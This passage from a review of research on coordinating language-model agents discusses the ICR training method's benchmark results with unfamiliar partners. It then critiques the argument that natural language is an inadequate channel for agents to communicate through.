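ICR scored 47% higher than the next-best method in the Weights Task with free dialogue and 39% higher in the restricted version. On the card task, it led by six points in both versions. Nath and Krishnaswamy also report that ICR had a higher gain in common ground on the card task, 3.35 compared with 2.94 for PPO. This measure counts the new types of solution raised during the discussion, so it reflects how widely the group searched more than what its members agreed on.

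The agents did use the suggestions. In a smaller test with 50 dialogues per task, hiding the content of the suggestions lowered ICR's scores to 7.23 and 0.75. PPO trained with the warning in half of the prompts, but without the second penalty, scored only 8.34 and 0.79, so the penalty seems to matter more than the warning.

The penalty also has to be the right size. Of the three values of λ_I tested on the cards, 0.2 worked best. With 0.01, the agent earned less reward, and with 1.0 it put consistency ahead of solving the task. Nath and Krishnaswamy prove that the penalty limits how far the policy can fall short of the best one, but this limit also depends on how well the agent does the task, and a large penalty can make its task performance worse.

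These results don't directly show that ICR agents separate good advice from bad. GPT-4o was told to help the group reason, and the main results don't measure how often agents accepted correct suggestions and rejected wrong ones. A better test would insert "flip the 9" and "flip the 8" at the same point in matched dialogues and compare the agents' answers.

### Unfamiliar partners

Nath and Krishnaswamy expect ICR agents to cope better with unfamiliar partners because the agents learn to judge suggestions on their merits. Their evidence is a single test in which an untrained Llama-3-8B replaced GPT-4o as the intervention agent. ICR's score fell from 14.06 to 8.45 in the Weights Task and from 0.88 to 0.80 in the card task. Both scores were still better than when the suggestions were hidden altogether, so the agents benefited somewhat from a partner they hadn't trained with.

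The drop may have occurred because the new partner was unfamiliar, because it was weaker, or both. To separate these causes, the experimenters would need to test ICR and the baselines with a new partner whose advice is about as good as GPT-4o's but differs in style. DPO scored 9.56 with GPT-4o, but the researchers don't report its score with the weaker partner, so it isn't known whether ICR kept its lead.

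The collaborators in these groups had also all received the same training. Nath and Krishnaswamy acknowledge that they haven't tested ICR agents with collaborators trained by other methods. That gap would matter to a developer who wants an agent that can join any team, because agents trained together may share habits that outsiders don't know. Agents that infer a partner's intentions during the task, like those in the two-option game and the burrito kitchen, have a way to adjust to such habits, while ICR fixes the agent's way of judging advice before it meets the partner.

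### Whether language itself is the problem

Some researchers think that no adjustment of this kind is enough. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that agents built on language models are structurally unsuited to coordination. In their view, next-token training teaches a model to continue a text but gives it no mechanism for keeping a role or tracking what depends on a partner, and natural language is a poor way for models to communicate because their internal states are long lists of numbers.

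They describe the second problem as a mapping *f* from internal states to messages. If A is in state *h* and sends *f*(*h*), B has to reconstruct *h* from the text. Many states lead to the same message, so the reconstruction *ĥ* will almost always differ from *h*, and the error

δ = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖

accumulates over the conversation until the agents' behaviour diverges. Zhou and colleagues conclude that better prompts and more rounds of dialogue can't solve this, and that developers should consider models built for structured communication from the start.

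The information that text loses matters only if the partner needs it. When B announces that it is getting the blue box, A doesn't need the rest of B's internal state to choose the red one. Errors also don't have to accumulate. A misunderstanding can end when A finds a shelf empty or B asks a question. Zhou and colleagues' formula for the total loss adds up squared errors over all turns, so the total can't decrease as a conversation goes on, even if the agents understand each other better with every message.

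Several results from earlier sections count against the strong version of the argument. Adding one sentence was enough to solve Heng's hidden-event tasks, and written beliefs helped GPT-4 agents avoid invalid actions in the bomb-defusal task. Human pairs did well in CooperBench with ordinary messages, so its tasks don't require a richer channel. That result is still compatible with the other half of the argument, that the models are at fault.

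But further training can help without a new architecture. In the Weights Task with free dialogue, ICR scored more than twice as high as the imitation model it started from. Training on consistent planner-actor exchanges also improved agents in Sokoban and MiniGrid. Two copies of GPT-4o scored higher than ICR, at 15.23 and 0.91, without any of this training, although Nath and Krishnaswamy note that GPT-4o may have seen similar problems before. All of these models began with next-token training.

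There is better support for a weaker claim, that free conversation is a bad way to keep track of shared state. AECP's contracts and the provenance records described earlier both worked better than free messages, though these records are still text written by ordinary language models. Structure doesn't always help. All six methods on the cards did slightly better with free dialogue than with structured stances, but the two versions used different scoring.

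Researchers could test the strong claim by letting two copies of a model exchange either text or internal states on the same coordination tasks, with equal training for each channel. The tasks should include some where a short message contains everything the partner needs. If text did as well as internal states on those tasks and worse on the others, the loss of information would limit some kinds of teamwork, but it couldn't explain why agents collide over two boxes.
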